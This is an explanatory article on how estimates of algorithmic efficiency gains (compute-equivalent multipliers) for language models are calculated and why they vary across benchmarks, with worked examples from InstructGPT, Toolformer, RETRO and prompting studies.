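# Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency gains in language models differ across benchmarks and skills

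## What a compute-equivalent gain measures

In machine learning, algorithmic efficiency describes how much computation a model needs in training to reach a given level of ability. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now reach a given test score with a fraction of the training computation it once took, because developers have found better training methods and better text to train on. Researchers often express the saving as one number. If a developer would need five times the computation to get the same score without some technique, the technique is "worth 5×". Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) called this number the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*.

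A compute-equivalent gain depends heavily on the test used to measure it. For InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 3,900× on instruction following and no gain on many other language tests.

### Training compute and test scores

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a stretch of text. Its predictions depend on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

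Most training compute has traditionally gone into pre-training, the main run on general text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The largest runs likely passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of the report.

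Post-training is everything developers do to the model after that. In instruction tuning, they train it on examples of requests and good replies. In reinforcement learning, they let the model produce answers and reward the good ones. Reasoning training, a newer kind of post-training, teaches the model to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. These stages can be cheap for what they achieve. In the cases that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, the extra training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original run.

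Researchers measure a model's performance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. The score is usually the percentage of correct answers. A benchmark's floor is the score of a model that cannot do the task at all, which is about 25% if every question has four options and the model guesses. Its ceiling is the highest score a model can get in practice, which can be below 100% because some answer keys contain mistakes.

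Suppose a developer trains the same kind of model several times, with more compute each time and always without the improvement under study. These models form a baseline family, and their scores tend to rise fairly regularly with compute. Researchers plot the scores on an axis where each step means ten times more compute, and the slope is the number of percentage points the score gains per step. They often draw the plot as a straight line for convenience, but Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, cautions in its Gradient Updates newsletter that a straight line suits broad measures of capability better than scores on a single benchmark.

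### The definition

Take a model that a developer trained with compute $C$, using the improvement, and note its score. Then find the compute $C'$ at which the baseline family, without the improvement, reaches the same score. The compute-equivalent gain is

$$\frac{C'}{C}$$

and "multiplier" is a handy short name for it. Very often nobody has trained a baseline model at exactly $C'$, so researchers must estimate it from the models that do exist, by methods that can disagree.

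Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain. A developer who spends 10^24 FLOP and uses techniques that give a 5× efficiency gain has an effective compute of 5×10^24 FLOP. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the same improvement as either less compute for the same capability or more capability for the same compute. Epoch AI illustrates the second with two OpenAI models that took the same amount of training compute. On MMLU, a broad exam, gpt-oss-20b scores substantially higher than the much older GPT-3. Converting that difference in points into a multiplier requires knowing how quickly the older kind of model's MMLU score rises with more compute.

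A compute-equivalent gain can change with scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small LSTMs, an older kind of network, and small Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and measured how well each predicted text. To reach a lenient target, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM, and to reach a stricter one it needed 29 times less. They therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, and any single multiplier as one point on that function.

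The combined gain from several improvements can also differ from the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time, the product of the gains was 21.7×, but all of the improvements together gave 7.9×. Multiplying published gains to estimate effective compute will therefore probably give too high a figure.

The definition covers only training compute, so $C'/C$ leaves out the extra compute a model uses each time it reasons at length before answering.

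### One-off gains and yearly rates

Some published multipliers describe a single technique and others describe a whole field's progress per year, and the two are easy to confuse. Epoch AI lists both in one table, with roughly 10× for the step to early reasoning models and a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of 3× per year for pre-training. A developer gets the 10× gain only once, when making that step, while the 3× gain compounds to about 80× over four years.

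Converting a compute-equivalent gain into an annual rate requires a time span, and short spans produce absurd results. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain in one month is an annual rate of $5^{12}$, or about 240 million-fold. Epoch AI gives this example as a warning and doubts that it reflects software progress at all.

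Another problem with yearly rates is that they depend on the model used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models, which are Transformers that use only part of their weights for each piece of text. The multiplier grows by about 63% a year when the baseline is the LSTM, but it stays at 2× when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate is zero. The rates differ, even though the models in the series are the same, because compute increases along the series and the Transformer's lead over the LSTM grows with compute.

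Estimates of the total efficiency gain depend on the scale of compute considered. Ho and colleagues estimated that pre-training became 22,000× more efficient between 2012 and 2023. For the same period, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a gain of 3,360× at the compute of leading models, and perhaps only 20× at 10^16 FLOP. Their figure for leading models is extrapolated from very small experiments, so I would not rely on its exact size, but the gap between large and small scale is hard to dismiss.

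### One technique, two multipliers

A hypothetical example shows how the choice of benchmark affects the compute-equivalent gain. A laboratory tests a baseline family of models on a knowledge quiz and an instruction-following test. It then applies a new post-training technique to the smallest model.

| Model | Training compute | Knowledge quiz | Instruction test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 40% | 40% |
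| Baseline | 2 | 46% | 41% |
| Baseline | 10 | 60% | 43.5% |
| Baseline | 50 | 74% | 46% |
| With the technique | 1 | 46% | 46% |

The technique adds six points on both tests. On the quiz, a baseline model needs twice the compute to score 46%, so the gain is 2×. On the instruction test, it needs fifty times the compute for the same six-point increase, so the gain is 50×. The gains differ only because scores rise with compute at different rates, by 20 points per tenfold increase on the quiz and by 3.5 points on the instruction test.

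The table would look the same whether the 50× gain reflects a real difference in how models learn or a problem with the measurement. General text may teach a model facts but do little to teach it to follow instructions, while the technique teaches this directly. In that case, 50× accurately compares two ways of acquiring an ability. But the instruction test's slope might be flat because the test has so few questions that luck moves the score by several points, or because the baseline models score close to its floor or ceiling. The technique's training data might also include the test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination. Or it might contain no test questions but still give the model practice with their kind and format, which is called training on the test task.

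When Davidson and colleagues proposed the measure, they warned that a high gain can simply mean that more training compute does little for that test. They also warned that a gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute. Extra compute tends to improve many abilities at once, whereas teaching a model to use a calculator mostly improves its arithmetic.

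### Early measurements on separate tasks

Researchers were calculating efficiency multipliers for individual tasks before today's chatbots existed. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) calculated how much less compute later systems needed to match landmark systems in several fields. Their main case was AlexNet, the 2012 network whose results on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, set off the wave of interest in neural networks.

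| Task | Earlier system | Later system | Reduction in compute | Time span | Doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | AlexNet | EfficientNet | 44× | 7 years | 16 months |
| Image recognition (ImageNet) | ResNet | EfficientNet | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT | Transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
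| Go | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

(Two of the time spans are uncertain. The paper's own table has six years for AlexNet, but its abstract has seven, which fits the 16-month doubling time. For Dota, OpenAI gave three months in its blog post on the results.)

The calculation is simple where the data exist. Seq2Seq took about 4.0×10^19 FLOP to train. The base version of the Transformer took 3.3×10^18 FLOP, and it matched Seq2Seq after about 20% of that, or 6.6×10^17 FLOP. Dividing Seq2Seq's training compute by this last figure gives a compute-equivalent gain of about 61.

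Each row of the table compares its own pair of systems over its own time span, so the differences between rows don't reflect the tasks alone. Hernandez and Brown noted that the Go and Dota gains were mostly the work of single research groups over short periods. Even within translation, the factor is 61× for matching Seq2Seq but 9× for matching GNMT, a later and better system.

Measurement details also affected the estimate. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images to reach its final accuracy of 79.1%, but it was already at 78.8% after 62. Hernandez and Brown note that the headline figure would have been 30× instead of 44× if AlexNet's developers had stopped there. They also smoothed the schedule for lowering the newer networks' learning rate during training, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy.

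In their experiments, VGG-11 needed about 1.4 times more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but went on to reach a higher accuracy. VGG-11's multiplier is therefore below 1 at AlexNet's accuracy and undefined above it, because AlexNet never got higher as its developers trained it. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* later criticised the approach for its sensitivity to the exact benchmark and threshold.

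Hernandez and Brown nevertheless used a single number to estimate the growth in effective compute. The compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied this by 25, the efficiency gain on ImageNet up to 2018, to get a 7.5-million-fold rise. OpenAI compared the adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation. The analogy is good, and it also shows the estimate's weakness, since an inflation figure needs an agreed basket of goods and this estimate used only image recognition. Using the factor of 61 for translation instead would have given about 18 million. Hernandez and Brown called this part of the paper speculative and thought 25 was probably too low.

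They left open whether the techniques behind the ImageNet gain would help as much on other tasks, and named certain reasoning tasks where the gains might be small. Language models allow a more precise version of this question, because one model can be tested on dozens of benchmarks while the technique, the training run and the baseline family stay the same.

### The benchmarks that recur

Eight benchmarks come up again and again in this literature.

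| Benchmark | Content | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions across many academic and professional subjects, from chemistry to law | One of four options |
| MMLU-Pro | A harder version of MMLU with more reasoning | One of up to ten options |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry; a selected subset of the larger GPQA | One of four options |
| GSM8K | Grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps | A number |
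| MATH | Problems from high-school mathematics competitions | A number or expression |
| AIME | A yearly American contest for strong high-school students, much harder than GSM8K | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks in Python | Code that must pass automatic tests |
| IFEval | Requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required format | Free text |

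Benchmarks differ in how much room they leave for improvement. By late 2025, leading models scored over 90% on MMLU and over 80% on GPQA, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Benchmarks also differ in what they require of a model. A model can often correct a calculation error on GSM8K by reasoning longer, but no amount of reasoning will supply an obscure fact on MMLU that it never learned. IFEval requires little specialist knowledge but close attention to the wording of the request.

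## Turning a benchmark score into a compute multiplier

Researchers can estimate $C'$, the compute the baseline family would need to reach the improved model's score, by comparing two existing models, drawing a straight line through the baseline scores, or fitting an S-shaped curve to them.

### Comparing a small improved model with a large plain one

The most cautious method needs no assumption about how scores rise with compute. Researchers look for a small model with the improvement that outscores a larger model without it. Since the larger model falls short of the target score, the baseline family would need even more compute than that model took, so

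$$\frac{C'}{C} > \frac{C_{\text{large}}}{C_{\text{small}}}$$

Davidson and colleagues applied this to LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), a program that has a language model try several courses of action, rate them and pursue the promising ones. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 with LATS outscored GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. They estimate that GPT-4 took roughly ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS is more than 10×.

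However, the bound can never exceed the ratio of compute between the largest plain model and the smallest improved one. Google trained its PaLM models, which range from 8 billion to 540 billion weights, on the same amount of text, so their compute is proportional to their number of weights. No experiment on PaLM can therefore show a bound above about 67×, however good the technique. If the bound is 10× on one benchmark and 67× on another, the difference may come only from which models the experimenters had.

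If the small improved model scores lower than the large plain one, the same ratio is an upper limit, so the true gain lies between 1× and that ratio. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about the scores in between.

### Drawing a straight line

The usual assumption is that the baseline score $S$ rises by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in compute:

$$S(C) = a + b\,\log_{10} C$$

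Here $b$ is the slope and $a$ is a constant. Suppose the baseline model scores $S_0$ at compute $C$, and the improved model scores $S_1$ at the same compute. By definition the baseline family reaches $S_1$ at $C'$, so $S_1 = a + b\log_{10} C'$. Subtracting $S_0 = a + b\log_{10} C$ removes the constant:

$$S_1 - S_0 = b\,(\log_{10} C' - \log_{10} C)$$

$$\log_{10}\frac{C'}{C} = \frac{S_1 - S_0}{b}$$

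The base-10 logarithm of the multiplier is the score gain divided by the slope. A gain equal to the slope gives a multiplier of 10×, and a gain of twice the slope gives 100×.

Davidson and colleagues applied this formula to process supervision, a way of training a verifier. A verifier is a model that rates candidate solutions to a mathematics problem so that the highest-rated one can be submitted as the answer. In process supervision, people mark every step of a solution and the verifier learns from those marks, whereas in the older method, outcome supervision, it learns only whether the final answer was right.

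With outcome supervision, a small model scored 52% on a mathematics benchmark, and a model with roughly 200 times the compute scored 72%. Process supervision raised the small model's score by about 8 points. If 20 points are worth a factor of 200, then 8 points are worth

$$200^{8/20} \approx 8$$

The multiplier is relative to a baseline that already had a verifier. The gain over a model without one would be larger.

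They made the same kind of calculation for LATS on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. GPT-4 scored 15 points more than GPT-3.5 with about ten times the compute. LATS scored 71, against 32 for ReAct, an earlier agent program, which is a difference of 39 points:

$$10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

I think the 8× estimate for process supervision is much better supported than the LATS estimate, although both slopes come from only two models. The process-supervision target of 60% lies between two measured scores, while the LATS calculation extends a line measured over 15 points to a gain of 39. If the difference between the two baseline models were off by three points in either direction, the process-supervision estimate would range from 6× to 12×, and the LATS estimate from about 150× to 1,800×.

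The LATS figure also depends on the compute ratio between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has not disclosed. With a ratio of 5 instead of 10, the estimate falls to about 66×, and with a ratio of 20 it rises to about 2,400×. The estimate also assumes that agents' scores rise with compute as fast as the scores of models answering directly, because the slope comes from direct answers and the 39 points from agents. Davidson and colleagues called the estimate very uncertain. In their written procedure, they ask for baseline scores at three or more scales before fitting a line.

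### What the slope does to the answer

In a comparison of models from many developers, Epoch AI found that each tenfold increase in compute raised scores by about 12 points on GPQA Diamond and about 17 on MATH Level 5, the hardest problems in MATH. A technique that adds 10 points to both scores is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by $10^{10/12}$, or 6.8, on GPQA Diamond and by $10^{10/17}$, or 3.9, on MATH Level 5.

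The difference widens as the gain grows, because the exponent is the gain divided by the slope. The last column below adds a hypothetical test on which more compute barely raises the score.

| Gain in score | GPQA Diamond (slope 12) | MATH Level 5 (slope 17) | Nearly flat test (slope 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2.6× | 2.0× | 46× |
| 10 points | 6.8× | 3.9× | about 2,200× |
| 20 points | 46× | 15× | about 4.6 million× |

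Nearly flat baselines occur in practice. Below 10^24 FLOP, most of the models in Epoch AI's comparison did little better than chance on GPQA Diamond, and some did worse because they failed to follow the question format. Llama 2-70B, at 8.1×10^23 FLOP, scored 25%, the rate expected from guessing. Fitting a line to models in that range would give a slope near zero, and therefore a very large multiplier for almost any improvement. The slope of 12 applies only above 10^24 FLOP.

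The formula can give a misleading multiplier when the larger model has the lower baseline score. Davidson and colleagues estimated the gain from chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step before it answers) on AQuA, a benchmark of algebra questions. Without the prompting, a model with 175 billion weights happened to score lower than one with 52 billion. The fitted line therefore sloped downwards, so a higher score corresponded to less compute. The formula gave a multiplier of 0.05 even though the technique had raised the score, and Davidson and colleagues dismissed the figure as meaningless.

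On some tasks the baseline family fails at every scale, so no finite $C'$ exists. For example, a plain language model cannot play Minecraft, however much compute is used to train it, because it has no way to act in the game. GPT-4 can play through Voyager, a program that turns its output into game actions. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for such cases and suggested comparing one agent program with another.

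### Fitting an S-shaped curve

A straight line eventually passes 100%, and it also falls below the guessing rate. An S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, avoids both problems. It starts near the floor $F$, rises most steeply in the middle and levels off at the ceiling $T$:

$$S(C) = F + \frac{T - F}{1 + e^{-k(\log_{10} C - m)}}$$

The number $m$ marks the middle of the rise, and $k$ sets how steep it is. After fitting the curve to the baseline family, researchers solve it for the compute at which it reaches the improved model's score:

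$$\log_{10} C' = m + \frac{1}{k}\,\ln\frac{S_1 - F}{T - S_1}$$

Dividing $C'$ by the improved model's compute gives the multiplier. Davidson and colleagues describe this last step for any fitted curve, although they fitted straight lines. Researchers have since used sigmoids for reasoning models.

On a made-up test with a floor of 25%, a ceiling of 95% and $k = 1$, the slope in the middle of the curve is 17.5 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute. A straight line with that slope would give a compute multiplier of 3.7× for any 10-point rise. The curve gives 3.8× for a rise from 55% to 65%, but 18× for a rise from 80% to 90% and 89× for one from 27% to 37%.

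Some of that difference is real, because each further point takes more compute near a ceiling. But the multiplier then depends on the ceiling, which nobody knows exactly. If the ceiling is 92% and the rest of the curve stays the same, the 18× becomes about 90×. An improved model that scores above the fitted ceiling has no finite multiplier.

A sigmoid also has four unknown parameters, compared with two for a straight line, so fitting one requires more baseline models, and few published experiments include many. With too few models, a line and a sigmoid can both fit the measured scores well but give very different estimates outside the measured range. Davidson and colleagues got their most extreme multiplier, 1.2 million for a mathematics model called Minerva, from a straight-line fit, and they took such figures as a sign that the line was wrong.

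### Choosing the baseline family

The definition assumes that developers trained the baseline models compute-optimally, meaning that they got the best score the compute allowed. With a given compute budget, they can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot, and a poor balance wastes compute. If only the large baseline model has a poor balance, its score is too low, which makes the slope too shallow and the multiplier too high.

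For example, the PaLM models were each trained on 780 billion tokens (words and word fragments). That is about 1.4 tokens per weight for the largest model and almost 100 for the smallest. A common recommendation, which Gundlach and colleagues followed in some of their experiments, is 20. The largest model was therefore trained on far too little text for its size, which inflates the estimated multiplier. The smallest was trained on more than the recommended amount, which lowers the estimate.

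Davidson and colleagues judged that using PaLM had led them to overestimate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which came out at about 9× or more on several benchmarks. They repeated the estimate with another model family, which they expected to be better balanced, and got between 1.2× and 2× on seven of eight benchmarks, all except AQuA. Model balance can't explain the whole drop, because the second set of benchmarks also contained less mathematics and symbol manipulation.

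Gundlach and colleagues give a formula for the compute wasted by a poor balance between model size and training data. It compares the influential Kaplan rule from 2020 with the Chinchilla rule that replaced it in 2022. The two are about equally efficient at 10^19 FLOP, but at 10^23 FLOP a model that follows the Kaplan rule uses about 7 times as much compute as it needs for its score. A baseline of models that follow the Kaplan rule could therefore overstate a multiplier several times over at large scale, but hardly at all at small scale.

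Researchers often lack a suitable model family, so they compare models from different developers. Davidson and colleagues did this for Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that Microsoft trained on explanations written by larger models. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a range of tests, but nobody outside OpenAI knew ChatGPT's training compute. They estimated that it was 4 to 24 times Orca's and settled on a value near the middle, 10×. Some of that 10× may come from other differences between the models, such as their architecture and original training text.

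Epoch AI's slopes have the same weakness, because they come from models that differ in much more than compute. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1-70B used almost the same training compute, about 8×10^24 FLOP, yet they scored 58% and 39% on MATH Level 5. At a slope of 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, that 19-point gap would equal a 13-fold difference in compute.

The slopes can look quite different within a single model family. Llama 3.1-405B used nearly five times the training compute of Llama 3.1-70B and scored 6 points higher on both GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. That is a slope of about 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, which would make a 10-point gain worth roughly 14× on both benchmarks instead of 6.8× and 3.9×. Two models are far too few to estimate a slope reliably, and an error of a few points in either score would change it a lot. Still, much of the difference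 between the slopes of 12 and 17 may come from the mix of models rather than the benchmarks.

### Compute matched, compute saved and the scale of the comparison

All the calculations so far start from the improved model and find the compute a baseline would need to match it. Researchers can also start from the baseline and find the smaller amount of compute the improved model would need to match its score. Hernandez and Brown measured compute savings this way, and Gundlach and colleagues define their gain this way too. Davidson and colleagues consider both definitions equally valid.

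If the improvement shifts the baseline's line sideways without changing its slope, the two calculations agree. If it makes the line steeper, they don't. The comparison of LSTMs and Transformers by Gundlach and colleagues is the clearest case. They measured each network's loss, which is its error in predicting text, and found that it fell with compute as

$$L_{\text{Transformer}} - 1.9 = 86.2\,C^{-0.093}$$

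$$L_{\text{LSTM}} - 1.9 = 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The Transformer's exponent is larger, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Solving the two equations for equal loss gives both kinds of multiplier:

| Compute of the starting model | LSTM compute needed to match the Transformer | Compute saved by replacing the LSTM |
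|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6× | 4× |
| 10^16 FLOP | 15× | 7× |
| 10^17 FLOP | 37× | 14× |

(These values use the published coefficients, which are rounded. The LSTM experiments stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so the higher values for matching the Transformer are extrapolations.)

A multiplier can measure how much more compute the baseline needs to match the improved model, or how much compute the improved model saves in reaching the baseline's score. For the same two curves, the first method gives a higher figure at every scale. The choice matters even more if the baseline stops improving altogether, because matching the improved model would then take infinite compute, while the compute saved in reaching the baseline's best score would still be finite.

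The multiplier also grows down each column, although the technique and the measure stay the same. The first version of the paper reported the Transformer's advantages as 6.3× and 26×, instead of 7.9× and 29×, and Epoch AI's newsletter places the earlier figures at 10^15 and 3×10^16 FLOP. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The gains from some other improvements hardly depend on scale. When Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with one that lacked several later refinements, their scaling exponents were almost equal, at 0.093 and 0.089.

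Davidson and colleagues calculated each gain at the scale of the experiment that introduced the technique and avoided extrapolating to larger models. Their list therefore includes gains measured at different scales.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their estimate of 3,360× for leading models and tested how much it depended on the exponents. They changed the gap between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed. The estimate ranged from 485× to 35,860×.

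## How gains from early post-training methods differ by benchmark

The 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues gave the first broad set of compute-equivalent gains for language models. They used scores from published papers on fourteen techniques rather than running experiments. Where they could, they compared a small model that used the technique with a large one that didn't. Most of the gains were above 5×, and many were above 20×. The survey also covers prompting methods, which involve no training.

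The survey covers older models, including GPT-3 (2020) and PaLM (2022), and developers have long since made instruction tuning a standard step. But the survey is still useful because it applies one measure to techniques that researchers had tested on many kinds of task.

| Technique | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | More than 3,900× on human preference | None on many language tests |
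| Toolformer (use of tools) | More than 20× on facts, arithmetic and dates | None on multilingual questions |
| RETRO (retrieval of stored text) | About 43× on Wikipedia text | Almost none on summaries |
| Few-shot prompting | More than 26× on SuperGLUE | About 2× on two question sets |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | More than 67× on joining letters | 1.2× on MMLU |

### InstructGPT

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors, called labellers, wrote good replies to requests, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these demonstrations. The labellers then ranked several replies to the same request, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce replies that the reward model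 rated highly.

OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 into InstructGPT at three sizes, with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Labellers preferred the replies of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the largest GPT-3, even when OpenAI gave GPT-3 a prompt with examples of good replies. All the GPT-3 models were trained on the same amount of text, so the largest took about 130 times as much compute to train as the smallest. On human preference, fine-tuning therefore improved the smallest model by more than a 130-fold increase in training compute would have.

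Davidson and colleagues reached 3,900× by multiplying two lower bounds, 30 and 130. They judged that training on demonstrations improved on a well-prompted GPT-3 by more than a 30-fold increase in compute would, and that reinforcement learning then added more than a further 130-fold increase would. A footnote to the same passage instead gives 4 × 130 = 520. OpenAI's experiment supports neither product directly, because its models span only a factor of 130. Reaching 3,900× requires assuming that the 30-fold advantage would also hold against a plain model about 30 times larger than the largest GPT-3, which the experiment did not include.

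Human preference was also what the reinforcement learning optimised, so Davidson and colleagues call the metric overly optimistic. Ouyang and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing on requests from customers whose data they had not used in training and by hiring new labellers. The new labellers favoured InstructGPT about as strongly as the original ones did, so the model had not merely learned the tastes of 40 people. But both groups were judging the kind of reply that the training had targeted, on the kind of request it had targeted.

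A comparison in the same paper shows how much that match matters. OpenAI also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. These models did only about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to them nearly 80% of the time. The public collections consist largely of tasks with easily checked answers, such as classification, whereas about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming.

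### InstructGPT on standard tests

The gains look very different on ordinary benchmarks. The last column of the table below compares the smallest InstructGPT with the smallest and largest GPT-3.

| Test | GPT-3, 1.3B | GPT-3, 175B | InstructGPT, 1.3B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (true and informative answers) | 19.3% | 25.1% | 28.5% | More than 130× |
| News summaries (overlap with a reference summary) | 0.182 | 0.196 | 0.214 | More than 130× |
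| SST (is a film review positive or negative?) | 59.2% | 89.8% | 81.2% | Between 1× and 130× |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 54.9% | 78.1% | 55.2% | About 1× |
| French–English translation (BLEU score) | 30.7 | 38.9 | 25.8 | Below 1× |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage, F1 score) | 52.0 | 64.3 | 45.5 | Below 1× |
| DROP (counting and arithmetic on a passage, F1 score) | 17.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 | Below 1× |

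InstructGPT's gain exceeds 130× on the tests where GPT-3 improved least with size. On the summaries, 130 times the compute raised GPT-3's score by 0.014, while InstructGPT's technique raised it by 0.032. Extending a straight line through the two GPT-3 scores, with compute on a log scale, would put InstructGPT's gain at about 70,000×. On HellaSwag, where the larger GPT-3 scored 23 points higher than the smaller one, the technique added almost nothing.

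Davidson and colleagues list the same gain, more than 130×, for a second summarisation test made from Reddit posts. But in OpenAI's results table, each of the twelve models has identical scores on the news and Reddit tests, to three decimal places. That is very probably a copying error, so the two results should count as one.

The TruthfulQA result is also weaker than it looks. The benchmark consists of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and larger models are not reliably better at answering them truthfully. Counting all true answers, informative or not, the smallest GPT-3 scores 31.2% and the largest 28.4%. Even without post-training, then, the smallest model beats one with 130 times its compute. InstructGPT's 29.7% also beats the largest GPT-3, but it is below the score of the plain model of the same size.

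OpenAI compared the smallest InstructGPT with the largest GPT-3 using two scoring rules and three prompts. The standard version of InstructGPT won three of the six comparisons, tied one and lost two. OpenAI had mixed some of GPT-3's original training text into that version's training to limit its losses on other tests. A version trained without that text won all six comparisons. Whether the gain exceeds 130× therefore depends on the prompt, the scoring rule and whether the training included that text.

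The losses on reading tests seem to come partly from the form of the answers. When the prompt included a few solved examples, InstructGPT's deficit on SQuADv2 shrank from 6.5 points to 0.5. The small model could evidently still find answers in a passage when shown what an answer should look like. On translation, the deficit only fell from 4.9 points to 3.7, so a lack of examples doesn't explain all of the losses.

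### Tools that help with some questions

*Toolformer* (2023) describes how to teach a language model to use a calculator, a question-answering system, a search engine, a translator and a calendar. The researchers had GPT-J, a model with about 6 billion weights, insert calls to these tools into ordinary web text. They kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on the resulting text. Davidson and colleagues compared the trained model with GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train.

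| Test | GPT-J | GPT-J trained to use tools | GPT-3, 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems (ASDiv) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| Missing facts in a sentence (T-REx) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 43.9 | 48.8 | 65.9 |
| Calculations with dates (Dateset) | 3.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| German questions about an English text (MLQA) | 16.5 | 13.5 | 1.1 |

The model improved on arithmetic because it calculates badly on its own and used a calculator on 97.9% of the questions. For trivia, the researchers switched off the question-answering system, which other researchers had trained on one of the three question sets. The model had to rely on a simple search engine that often returned irrelevant pages, and it could not rephrase a failed search. Its score rose but stayed well below GPT-3's. Davidson and colleagues credit the model with a gain of more than 7× on these question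 sets because it beat OPT-66B, another large model. However, plain GPT-J already scored about as well as OPT-66B on them, so this lower bound is weak evidence of a gain from the tools.

The date test has a similar problem. It includes questions such as which day of the week it was 30 days ago, and a model can't learn today's date from any amount of training text. GPT-3 scored lower than plain GPT-J. The calendar clearly helped, but "more than 20×" describes the gain poorly because more compute doesn't improve scores on this test.

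On the multilingual questions, the extra training on web text lowered the German score by 4.6 points, and the translator then raised it by 1.6. The researchers suggest that the web text differed too much from GPT-J's original training data. Davidson and colleagues rightly report no gain here. Applying their rule mechanically would have given a gain of more than 20× for German, because the model scored 13.5 and GPT-3 scored 1.1. But GPT-3 failed mostly because it did not answer in English, which the prompt required.

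### Retrieval helps when the answer is in the database

*RETRO* searches a large store of text for passages similar to what a language model has read so far and feeds them to the model as it predicts the rest. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021) tested it on several kinds of text. For versions that added retrieval to an already trained model, Davidson and colleagues calculated gains of 8× and 17× on C4 (web pages) and about 43× on Wikitext103 (Wikipedia articles). They found almost no gain on Curation Corpus, a set of news summaries, or on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage.

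Retrieval helps more when the database contains more useful text. Wikipedia articles share facts and phrasing with many other web pages, so retrieval often finds text similar to what the model has to predict next. A news summary contains only information from the article the model is given, so there is little to look up. The same is probably true of LAMBADA, since the clues to the missing word are in the passage itself.

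Copies of the test text in the retrieval store explain some of the Wikipedia gain, but not all of it. In a separate experiment on Wikitext103, the researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step. It fell from 23.0 without retrieval to 19.0 with a store of 4 billion tokens from Wikipedia, and to 3.9 with the full store of 1.8 trillion. The researchers attribute the last figure partly to overlapping passages that their filter missed. But retrieval also helped at every model size on Wikipedia articles that people wrote or heavily edited after the store was complete.

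The 43× figure is the largest bound the experiment could produce, because the largest model without retrieval had about 43 times as many weights as the smallest model with retrieval.

### Prompts that reveal what a model can do

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved examples in the prompt before the real question. Davidson and colleagues estimated that it gave GPT-3 a gain of about 2× on PhysicalQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and on CoQA, a set of conversational questions. On SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, a 6.7-billion-weight model given examples beat the 175-billion-weight model without them, which implies a gain of more than 26×.

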